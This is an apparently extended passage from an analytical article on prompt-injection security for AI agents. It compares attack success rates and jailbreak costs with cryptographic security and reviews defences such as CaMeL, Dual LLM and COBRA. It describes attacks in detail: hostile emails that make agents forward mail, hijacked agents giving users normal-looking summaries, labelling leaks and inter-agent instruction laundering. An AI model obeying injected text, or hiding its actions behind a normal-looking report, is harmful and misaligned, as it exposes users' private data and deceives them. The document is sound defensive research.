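Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training has made injection much harder. He still advises against using an agent in a production system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. An occasional hijacking is tolerable when an agent only drafts replies for its user to approve, but a single one could do lasting harm if the agent can delete a company's records on its own.

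Nobody has a good estimate of how often injections succeed in ordinary use. The contest showed that agents can carry out an attack and then give the user a normal-looking summary, which would leave many victims with nothing to report. *INFUSE* found that agents rarely refuse an injected instruction openly, so failed attacks can also go unnoticed. Logs of the agent's actions may contain evidence of both successful and failed attacks, but they are often too long for a user to check.

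Testing on real products could narrow this gap. Gray Swan has organised a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Participants attack the agent together with the software around it, so unlike tests of the model alone, the bounty should capture both safeguards outside the model and attack routes like the one EchoLeak used.

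## Whether raising the cost of attack is enough

Attack success rates below 1% would satisfy many engineers, because much of the security people rely on is also probabilistic. A thief might guess the PIN of a stolen bank card, and an eavesdropper might guess the key to an encrypted message. Defenders of alignment training can therefore reject the first premise of the argument against it, that a security boundary must hold for every input an attacker can supply. In their view, a defence is adequate if breaking it takes more resources than the attack is worth.

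### Security that depends on odds

Cryptographers have an exact definition of security against attackers with limited computing power. They call a scheme (t, ε)-secure if every attacker who performs at most t steps of computation succeeds with probability at most ε. This definition allows some attacks to succeed, but unlike a measured success rate, it covers every attacker within the computation limit, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

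A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. This calculation assumes that attackers have no method much faster than guessing, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in common use. Cryptographers believe it because experts have searched publicly for shortcuts for decades and found only small ones in the best ciphers. Trust in encryption therefore rests partly on failed attacks, as does trust in a well-tested model. But adaptive attackers broke most of the language model defences they tried, often within a few hundred queries.

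Passwords are a closer comparison. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the database has to hash guesses until one matches. Suppose the function is slow enough to limit the thief to 10,000 guesses a second. A random password of ten letters and digits has 62¹⁰ possibilities, which would take about 2.7 million years to exhaust. A password on a list of the million most common ones would be found within 100 seconds. The odds of guessing a password are easy to calculate if a machine picked it at random, but if a person picked it, the odds depend on human habits, which attackers learn from earlier leaks.

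Websites also add a salt, a random value that differs for each account, to a password before hashing it. A thief then has to hash a guess such as "sunshine1" separately for each account, instead of hashing it once and comparing the result with every account in the database.

Address-space randomisation is much easier to defeat by guessing. If a program has 65,536 possible places in memory and a wrong guess crashes it, an attacker who guesses once a second needs about nine hours on average, provided the layout stays the same after each crash. With 268 million places, the average rises to more than four years. However, a separate flaw that leaks one address can reveal the rest at once.

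| Defence | Chance per guess | Can anyone calculate it? | Does experience help the attacker? | Does a success carry over to other targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Yes, if no shortcut exists | Hardly | No |
| Random ten-character password, salted | 1 in 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | Yes | No | No |
| Password a person chose, salted | Varies widely | Only from past leaks | Yes | Where people reuse passwords |
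| Address-space randomisation | 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 268 million | Yes, if no address leaks | A leak can remove the protection | Usually not |
| Alignment training | From 1 in 1,400 to more than 1 in 2 in tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and its fallback model | No, only measure it | Yes | Often |

Alignment training is most like passwords that people choose, because its strength depends on what attackers have learned. It also has no equivalent of a salt. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so an attacker can reuse work done on one copy against all the others. Imitating salt by giving each customer a slightly different model would probably not help much, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on a robust model often worked on models from other companies.

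A reasonable version of the first premise requires a limit on what any attacker with a stated budget can achieve, and nobody has such a limit for a trained model.

### What happens after repeated attempts

The table compares the measured results of repeated attempts with the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 come from Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks on agents. Anthropic reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from tests with the automated attacker Shade. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

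| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.99% | 78.6% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula predicts, and rounding does not explain the gap. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 were 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%, the formula would give 5.1% after 15 attempts.

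The likely explanation is again that tasks differ in difficulty. If each attempt on task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the overall success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ across tasks. This expression rises steeply with p and then levels off, so a higher p adds little on tasks where the attack is already almost certain to succeed within k attempts. The overall rate is therefore lower than the formula gives for the average p, unless all tasks are equally hard.

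A simple model with two kinds of task fits the results for Opus 4.5 well. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of tasks and no chance on the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers equally well, but any of them would need some tasks that are far harder to attack than the average suggests.

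Opus 4.6 shows the same division more starkly. All the 200-attempt results in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, and its 78.6% is consistent with attacks succeeding on 11 of 14 tasks. If every attempt failed on the other three, attacks on those 11 must have succeeded about 23% of the time on average, so the overall average of 17.8% understates the risk on those tasks.

The three tasks where the attacks failed may not be safe either. An attack that works 1.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row. The formula also leaves out that an attacker can learn from failures and do better on later attempts. And a company that deploys an agent doesn't know in advance whether its setup is more like the tasks where the attacks failed or the ones where they succeeded.

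### One email, a million inboxes

Suppose an attacker sends the same hostile email to many users whose agents summarise their mail, and each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a leak. With 1,000 users, the attacker can expect one leak and has a 63% chance of at least one. With a million users, the attacker can expect 1,000 leaks.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the recipients use the same model. Anthropic warns that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. In the extreme case, a given email works on every agent or on none. If one in a thousand such emails works, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it to a million inboxes has a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting no leaks and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a million. The average is still 1,000 leaks.

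An attacker with a private copy of the same assistant can test malicious emails until one works. At a 0.1% success rate, this takes 1,000 tries on average, or about $20 if each try costs two cents. If better training made working emails ten times rarer, the search would cost about $200. For an attacker who sends the working email to a million inboxes, that raises the search cost per inbox from 0.002 cents to 0.02 cents.

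Real setups differ in their system prompts, tools and mail, so an email that works on the attacker's copy may work on only some of the others. But an email that works on just 1% of a million inboxes still compromises 10,000. If finding an attack costs c and each compromised inbox is worth v to the attacker, the attacker profits if the same email works on more than c/v inboxes, ignoring the small cost of sending it. Raising c makes small campaigns and attacks on people whose mail is worth little unprofitable. It does much less to protect a chief executive, whose inbox alone may be worth more than c.

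Mass mailing gives the defender one advantage, because a mail provider that sees the same hidden text in thousands of messages can block it. The attacker can then have a language model reword each copy, but some of the new versions will not work.

### What a jailbreak costs in expert time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers to attack their models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares how long it took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the older system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the newer one's, about forty times as long.

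This is good evidence that developers can make attacks much harder. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. The safeguards therefore made the attacker spend seven hours but did little to reduce what the attacker eventually got.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert attacked the older system using a weakness that someone else had discovered and made public, but had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. If the expert published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, at least until the developer fixed it.

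The improvement was uneven too. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily, and ten minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work each company puts into its defences. A model's general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

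In 2026, testers could still break safeguards against cyber misuse, including malware, in less than a day. AISI built a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

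If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400. That would be enough to deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal group that expects to extort large sums with the resulting malware. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff.

### Bounties and automated attackers

Bug bounties give another estimate of the cost. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. At the same hourly rate, that time would cost over $200,000, although not all bounty hunters have AISI's skills.

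Within days of the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed the safeguards with several coordinated agents, HEAL Security reports. Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek. A bounty for universal jailbreaks also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to get a single forbidden answer, which Amazon's researchers had done two days after the launch.

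Prompt injections can be much cheaper. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe paid $40,000 in prizes for about 272,000 attempts, or 15 cents each. At least 2,679 attempts succeeded, so the prize money came to less than $15 per successful attack. Participants also competed for reputation and enjoyment, and the organisers told them exactly what the agent had to do, so a criminal who hired people for the same job would probably pay more.

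Automated attackers can quickly reduce the effort an attack takes. Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning, resisted every attack from an early version of Shade on computer-use tasks. Anthropic asked for a new attacker because the old one no longer distinguished between models, and Gray Swan supplied a stronger version. It succeeded against Opus 4.5, which had not changed, in 28.0% of attempts and on 78.6% of tasks. The earlier result reflected how hard the model was to attack with the tools of the time, and the stronger version made attacks easier for everyone who had access to it.

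Developers can use the same tools to find weaknesses before attackers do, and GPT-Red and Shade both belong to organisations that work on defence. But developers have to build resistance again in each new model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. However, when tested without the released product's safeguards, it refused malicious requests as an agent less often than any other model in the comparison.

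### Spending more computation on each answer

A developer can also make attacks harder by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only how much computation each model spent on reasoning, and did not train the models against the attacks.

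In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled that space with example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. With very little reasoning, the model sometimes failed to work out what the attacker wanted, so slightly more reasoning initially helped the attacker.

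In another test, similar to the inbox case, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

With requests for harmful information, however, an attacking program allowed up to 25 rewordings of each request succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the model reasoned. It often began by removing any sign of bad intent. An informative answer to the innocent version could still help with the original purpose, and the model's policy might well permit it. Zaremba and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the rules. They list four things a model needs: to separate the parts of its input, to have rules, to know them, and to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with the last, so it is more promising for the inbox case,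 where the rule is fairly clear, than for the malware case.

Human testers also found o1-preview harder to break when it reasoned more, though not by a huge margin. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that worked at one level also carried over less often to higher levels, succeeding 36% of the time on the lowest level and 19% on the highest.

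Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is a modest gain compared with what cryptography offers, where one extra bit in a key doubles an attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user. Longer reasoning makes every request slower and more expensive, including the vast majority that come from honest users. But it also usually improves the answers, which training against attacks often does not.

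Attackers can target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that can get a model to reason less, and it worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A provider could watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But if the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One plausible reason is that forbidden material has more places to appear in a longer text. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most. On this account, reasoning makes adversarial training more valuable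 but cannot replace it.

Anthropic's tests with Shade do not show a consistent benefit from reasoning either. Against the stronger coding attacker, reasoning cut the attack success rate per attempt on Claude Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47%, but on Opus 5 the rate was slightly higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). In computer use, attacks on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 41.8% of attempts with extended reasoning and 19.0% without it. Anthropic's models and Shade's attacks are newer than those Zaremba and colleagues studied, so these results are better evidence about current agents than the arithmetic tests are.

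### When layers multiply and when they fail together

A developer can also combine defences. The probability that an attack gets past two layers is

P(past both) = P(past the first) × P(past the second, given that it got past the first).

If the model and the classifier fail independently, the classifier will miss emails that fool the model at its usual failure rate. If every email that fools the model also fools the classifier, the classifier adds no protection.

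Figures from Anthropic help show which case is closer to the truth. The table shows how Anthropic's prompt injection probes affected the stronger coding attacker's success rate per attempt. All four models could reason before acting.

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Success rate with probes as a share of the rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
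| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The probes helped least with Sonnet 5, the model that was hardest to hijack on its own. If the probes' mistakes were unrelated to the models' mistakes, the last column would be about the same in every row. Sonnet 5 had probably already learned to ignore the more obvious injections, which are also the ones that probes catch. The comparison is rough, because an older model answered many of the other models' requests and the probes may not perform equally well on every model. Still, multiplying the two layers' average failure rates would have made the combination with Sonnet 5 look much stronger than it was.

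Layers are less likely to miss the same attack if they check different things. Anthropic pairs the probes, which check incoming text, with a classifier that checks outgoing actions. A subtly worded malicious email may get past the probes, but it still has to trigger a tool call that sends mail to a stranger, and rewording the email doesn't hide the recipient's address. Two classifiers trained on the same attacks are more likely to miss the same ones.

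The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on the feedback they get. Suppose each of two independent layers stops 99% of attacks. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who learns which layer stopped each attempt may be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Finding wording that gets past the first layer takes 100 attempts on average, and finding an addition that gets past the second takes another 100, for a total of about 200. This works only if the addition doesn't cause the first layer to block the attack again. A provider can make this method harder by returning the same vague error whichever layer blocks a request, but this also makes it harder for honest users to tell what went wrong.

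A defensive layer can even weaken the others, as Anthropic's hacking classifier did by passing requests to an older model that was easier to hijack. In the browsing test without probes, other models took over in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of the attempts that switched models and under 1% of the rest. Some of this difference may come from the kind of attack that triggers a switch.

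### When a higher cost is enough

A defense with a small chance of failing on each attempt is enough when the system around it limits attempts and losses. A guess at a four-digit PIN has a 0.01% chance of being right, which is not far from the 0.07% of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in computer use. The PIN works because the bank keeps or blocks the card after three wrong guesses, limits daily withdrawals, and can often refund the customer.

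The value of noticing failed attacks is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. The attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, so the chance of succeeding first is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d).

Suppose each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the defender notices 1% of failures and shuts the attacker out at the first one noticed. The attacker then wins about 9% of the time. If the defender notices 10% of failures, this falls to about 1%. If nobody notices failures, the attacker eventually wins, however small the chance of success per attempt. Better training and better monitoring therefore reinforce each other, as long as shutting the attacker out ends the attack.

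In the malware case, a provider that runs its own model sees every request and can close accounts. Attackers can open new ones, but stolen identities and payment cards cost money, and each new account gives the provider more evidence. If training raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from ten to several hundred, the provider has many more chances to act. However, the provider can't take back working malware once the model has written it. These defenses also don't apply to downloaded models, which an attacker can query in private for as long as necessary.

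AISI argues that delay can be valuable. If the strongest models resist misuse for a time, defenders get what it calls an adaptation buffer, when they can fix vulnerable software and strengthen other protections before criminals have cheap access to the same abilities. The buffer ends, at the latest, when an unprotected model catches up, and AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

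The inbox case is less favourable to the defender. An attacker can practise on a private copy, where the victim's company cannot see failed attempts and d is therefore zero for that company. The attacker can then send the finished email to many people, so the first email a victim receives may already work. The provider may notice suspicious tests on its own servers, but not those on an open model from which the attack later transfers.

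Making attacks harder can still be enough for an agent whose mistakes are small and reversible. If the agent only sorts mail into folders, a successful attack might hide a message, but the user can move it back. The owner can also withdraw the agent's access once something looks wrong. If an agent can publish private mail or delete a company's only backup, the damage can't be undone, so the chance that any attack succeeds has to stay low across all the emails the agent ever handles.

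As Willison points out, the 6,000 failed attempts in the public challenge to an email agent don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Even if later attackers were no better than the participants, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, attacking each of a million inboxes once could cause up to 500 leaks, which could not be undone.

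## What limits outside the model can enforce

A hijacked email agent does no harm until ordinary software carries out its tool call. Developers can therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and build the software around it so that the attacker gains little. OpenAI trains its models heavily against prompt injection, but its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) still calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and advises companies to enforce limits that hold even when an agent is mistaken or manipulated.

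The nearest counterparts of a parameterised query keep untrusted text away from whatever chooses the agent's actions.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, written as ordinary software, passes messages between them and stores untrusted text in named variables.

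Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model learns only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
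4. The controller stores the quarantined model's answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text that the privileged model never reads. As with a value in a parameterised query, the email's contents don't matter because they cannot reach the component that issues commands.

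The controller can safely pass on an answer that it can check completely. For example, if the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is one of the five. Red Hat describes a broader version, in which unprivileged agents turn untrusted text into structured data with a few approved types and no free text. A date or a number can be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. However, the conversion can remove context that the privileged agent needs.

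Willison called the two-model design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model also undoes the protection.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues later pointed out another weakness. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address the variable holds, so the attacker gets it even though the agent took the steps the user wanted.

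### The inbox case in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL at Google DeepMind in 2025 to fix this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before any model reads untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits all their sources, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

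If the user asks for a summary of new email, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = get_new_emails()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
show_to_user(summary)
```

One of the emails contains the hidden instruction to forward private mail. The program is complete before any model reads that email, so the email cannot add a line to it. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no email tool. The forwarding fails because the program contains no call that sends mail, and the interpreter runs only what is in the program.

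The policy matters when the user's own request involves sending something. Suppose the user wants the summary sent to Dana, whose address is somewhere in the new mail:

```
emails  = get_new_emails()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
address = quarantined_model("Find Dana's address", emails)
send_email(recipient=address, body=summary)
```

This time the program does send mail, and a hostile email can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. But the interpreter has recorded that `address` came from the emails. If the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter either blocks the call on the last line or asks the user to approve the address. It applies the same check however persuasive the email was.

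### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main property that CaMeL provides, control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Tool outputs may determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but they cannot add new ones. CaMeL also enforces its policy on every tool call. These properties hold for any email, including one with an attack that nobody has thought of, and they do not depend on how well either model resists injection.

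These limits work only if the user's request contains no hostile text. A user who pastes in a web page exposes the privileged model to any hostile text on the page. The tool descriptions also have to be accurate, the policy has to forbid the right things, and the interpreter has to track every way one value can affect another.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two routes that CaMeL misses. One appears in programs like this, where the account balance is secret:

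```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a line that depends on a secret actually changes it. When the balance is above the threshold, the program changes `tmp`, which becomes secret, and then skips the line that would have changed `rich`. The value of `rich` now reveals the secret but still counts as public, so the interpreter lets the program send the email.

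The other leak comes from an ordinary Python loop that reruns the interpreter after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker could learn the whole secret one bit at a time by repeating the attempt.

An attacker would struggle to use either leak in the inbox case, because CaMeL keeps emails away from the model that writes the program. Both leaks are also ordinary software flaws that a programmer can fix by changing how the interpreter assigns labels. The new rule will apply to every input, which retraining a model cannot achieve.

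Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language for agents with a security theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified. The theorem is roughly that changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. It covers every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. On simulated banking tasks, an agent written in the new language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

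### What CaMeL costs

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of those banking tasks it completed. Garby and colleagues' agent, whose own checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, so much of CaMeL's loss may come from its particular policies rather than from labelling.

The fixed plan reduces task completion even without any policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks with its policies switched off. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle the output without seeing it. CaMeL did reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's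 output.

They also measured security on 949 attacked tasks, in which a coordinating agent passed work to several specialised agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

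The older models benefited greatly. The benchmark could not show any benefit for GPT-5.5, because none of its attacks worked on that model even without the defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5, and CaMeL's guarantee is most useful against such attacks. A company using a recent model has to weigh a measurable loss of completed tasks against protection from attacks whose frequency it does not know.

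*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defences using an attacker that rewrote each injection up to six times and learned only whether it had worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of completed tasks, by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones got through. Progent, which restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request, lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded against it on the same model.

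### When agents give each other instructions

The few attacks that beat CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into a sentence beginning "Send this summary to Julie" and gave it to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email.

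Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the text had changed from data into an instruction as it passed between them. The researchers prove that this can happen in any system of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to each other.

The fix is very close to a parameterised query. Each request between agents has a message, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a separate set of variables, which that model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any message that contains material from a tool. With this change, none of the 949 attacks worked on any of the five models, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

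### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that restrict an agent to make it more secure. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six such designs. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What planted text can still do |
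|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
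| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only as variables | Change what the variables contain |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, within any policy |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend choosing a pattern for each application. A customer service bot that only links to an order page or a password form can use the action selector with little loss of function. An email assistant needs one of the looser patterns, despite its risks.

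Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quicker test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In the inbox case, the agent reads strangers' emails and has access to private mail, so it should not be able to send messages freely. The developer could restrict it to trusted recipients, have the user approve each draft, or let it read mail only from trusted senders. Meta says the rule prevents the most serious consequences of injection but not lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answers.

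The 2026 proposal by Bhattarai and Vu replaces free-form tool calls with a finite set of permitted actions. The model proposes an action from the set, and a checker that contains no language model computes

σ(action, parameters, context) ∈ {allow, deny}.

The context includes the user's identity and labels for the data involved. If the answer is "allow", trusted software translates the proposal into a real tool call. Their theorem is that if σ is correct and every call goes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is outside the set or that σ denies. This nearly restates what a reference monitor does, so the hard part is writing σ.

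In one of Bhattarai and Vu's example policies, if the latest input was untrusted, the checker denies access to confidential data until the user confirms. But an inbox is both untrusted and confidential, so a strict version would interrupt the agent after every email. Bhattarai and Vu aim to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and lose less than 10% of completed tasks, but these figures are targets rather than results.

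Conventional isolation can also fail through misconfiguration, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes.

### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker who cannot add an action may still be able to do damage through the actions the user requested. In the inbox case, CaMeL stops the forwarding, but the hostile email still reaches the quarantined model and can change the summary. The summary might leave out a message about a contract deadline or give false bank details for a supplier. The interpreter can label the summary as untrusted but cannot check its accuracy. Alignment training is therefore still useful inside a system like CaMeL, because a quarantined model that resists injection produces fewer false summaries.

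A false summary can also trick the user into leaking private data. Willison imagines an injection that makes the agent encode private text as gibberish and tell the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. The user sends the data, so the agent never contacts the website. The controller can remove suspicious links and images, but it has to let the agent talk to its user.

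Attackers can also steer the agent's choice among permitted actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. Its programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for tasks with ordinary tools. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

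Many of these programs include a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen supplied the position to click, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. Clicking on a cookie notice was part of the plan, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity. A policy on clicks would not have helped either, because a click at a given position can close a notice or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

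*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such attacks in 74 configurations. Fixing the plan in advance made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate, which was 87.8% against the CaMeL-style agent and 90.5% against an ordinary agent with no isolation.

The COBRA system attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees anything untrusted. The branch that closes a cookie notice might be allowed to contact only the site the user named. COBRA checks the web requests that result from clicks instead of the clicks themselves, since a request shows which site it goes to and often what it does. It blocked every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of performance on ordinary tasks. However, the same team designed both the benchmark and COBRA, and many of the attacks test exactly the limits that COBRA enforces.

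Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA cannot check whether the condition for taking a branch is true, or count how often the agent repeats a permitted request. Suppose an agent may approve or reject loans based on the income stated in a document the applicant supplies. If the applicant forges the document, the agent approves the loan and every check passes. When permission depends on something that only an untrusted source can establish, COBRA tries to avoid this problem by asking the user.

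### Open-ended tasks and tired users

Policies work best when the user says exactly what to do. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. When the user asks to change an address and gives the new one in the prompt, outside content determines nothing. When the user asks to pay the bill in a file, the file determines the amount and the recipient. When the user asks to do everything on an online to-do list, the list determines even the actions, so no planner can write a program for the task without reading it.

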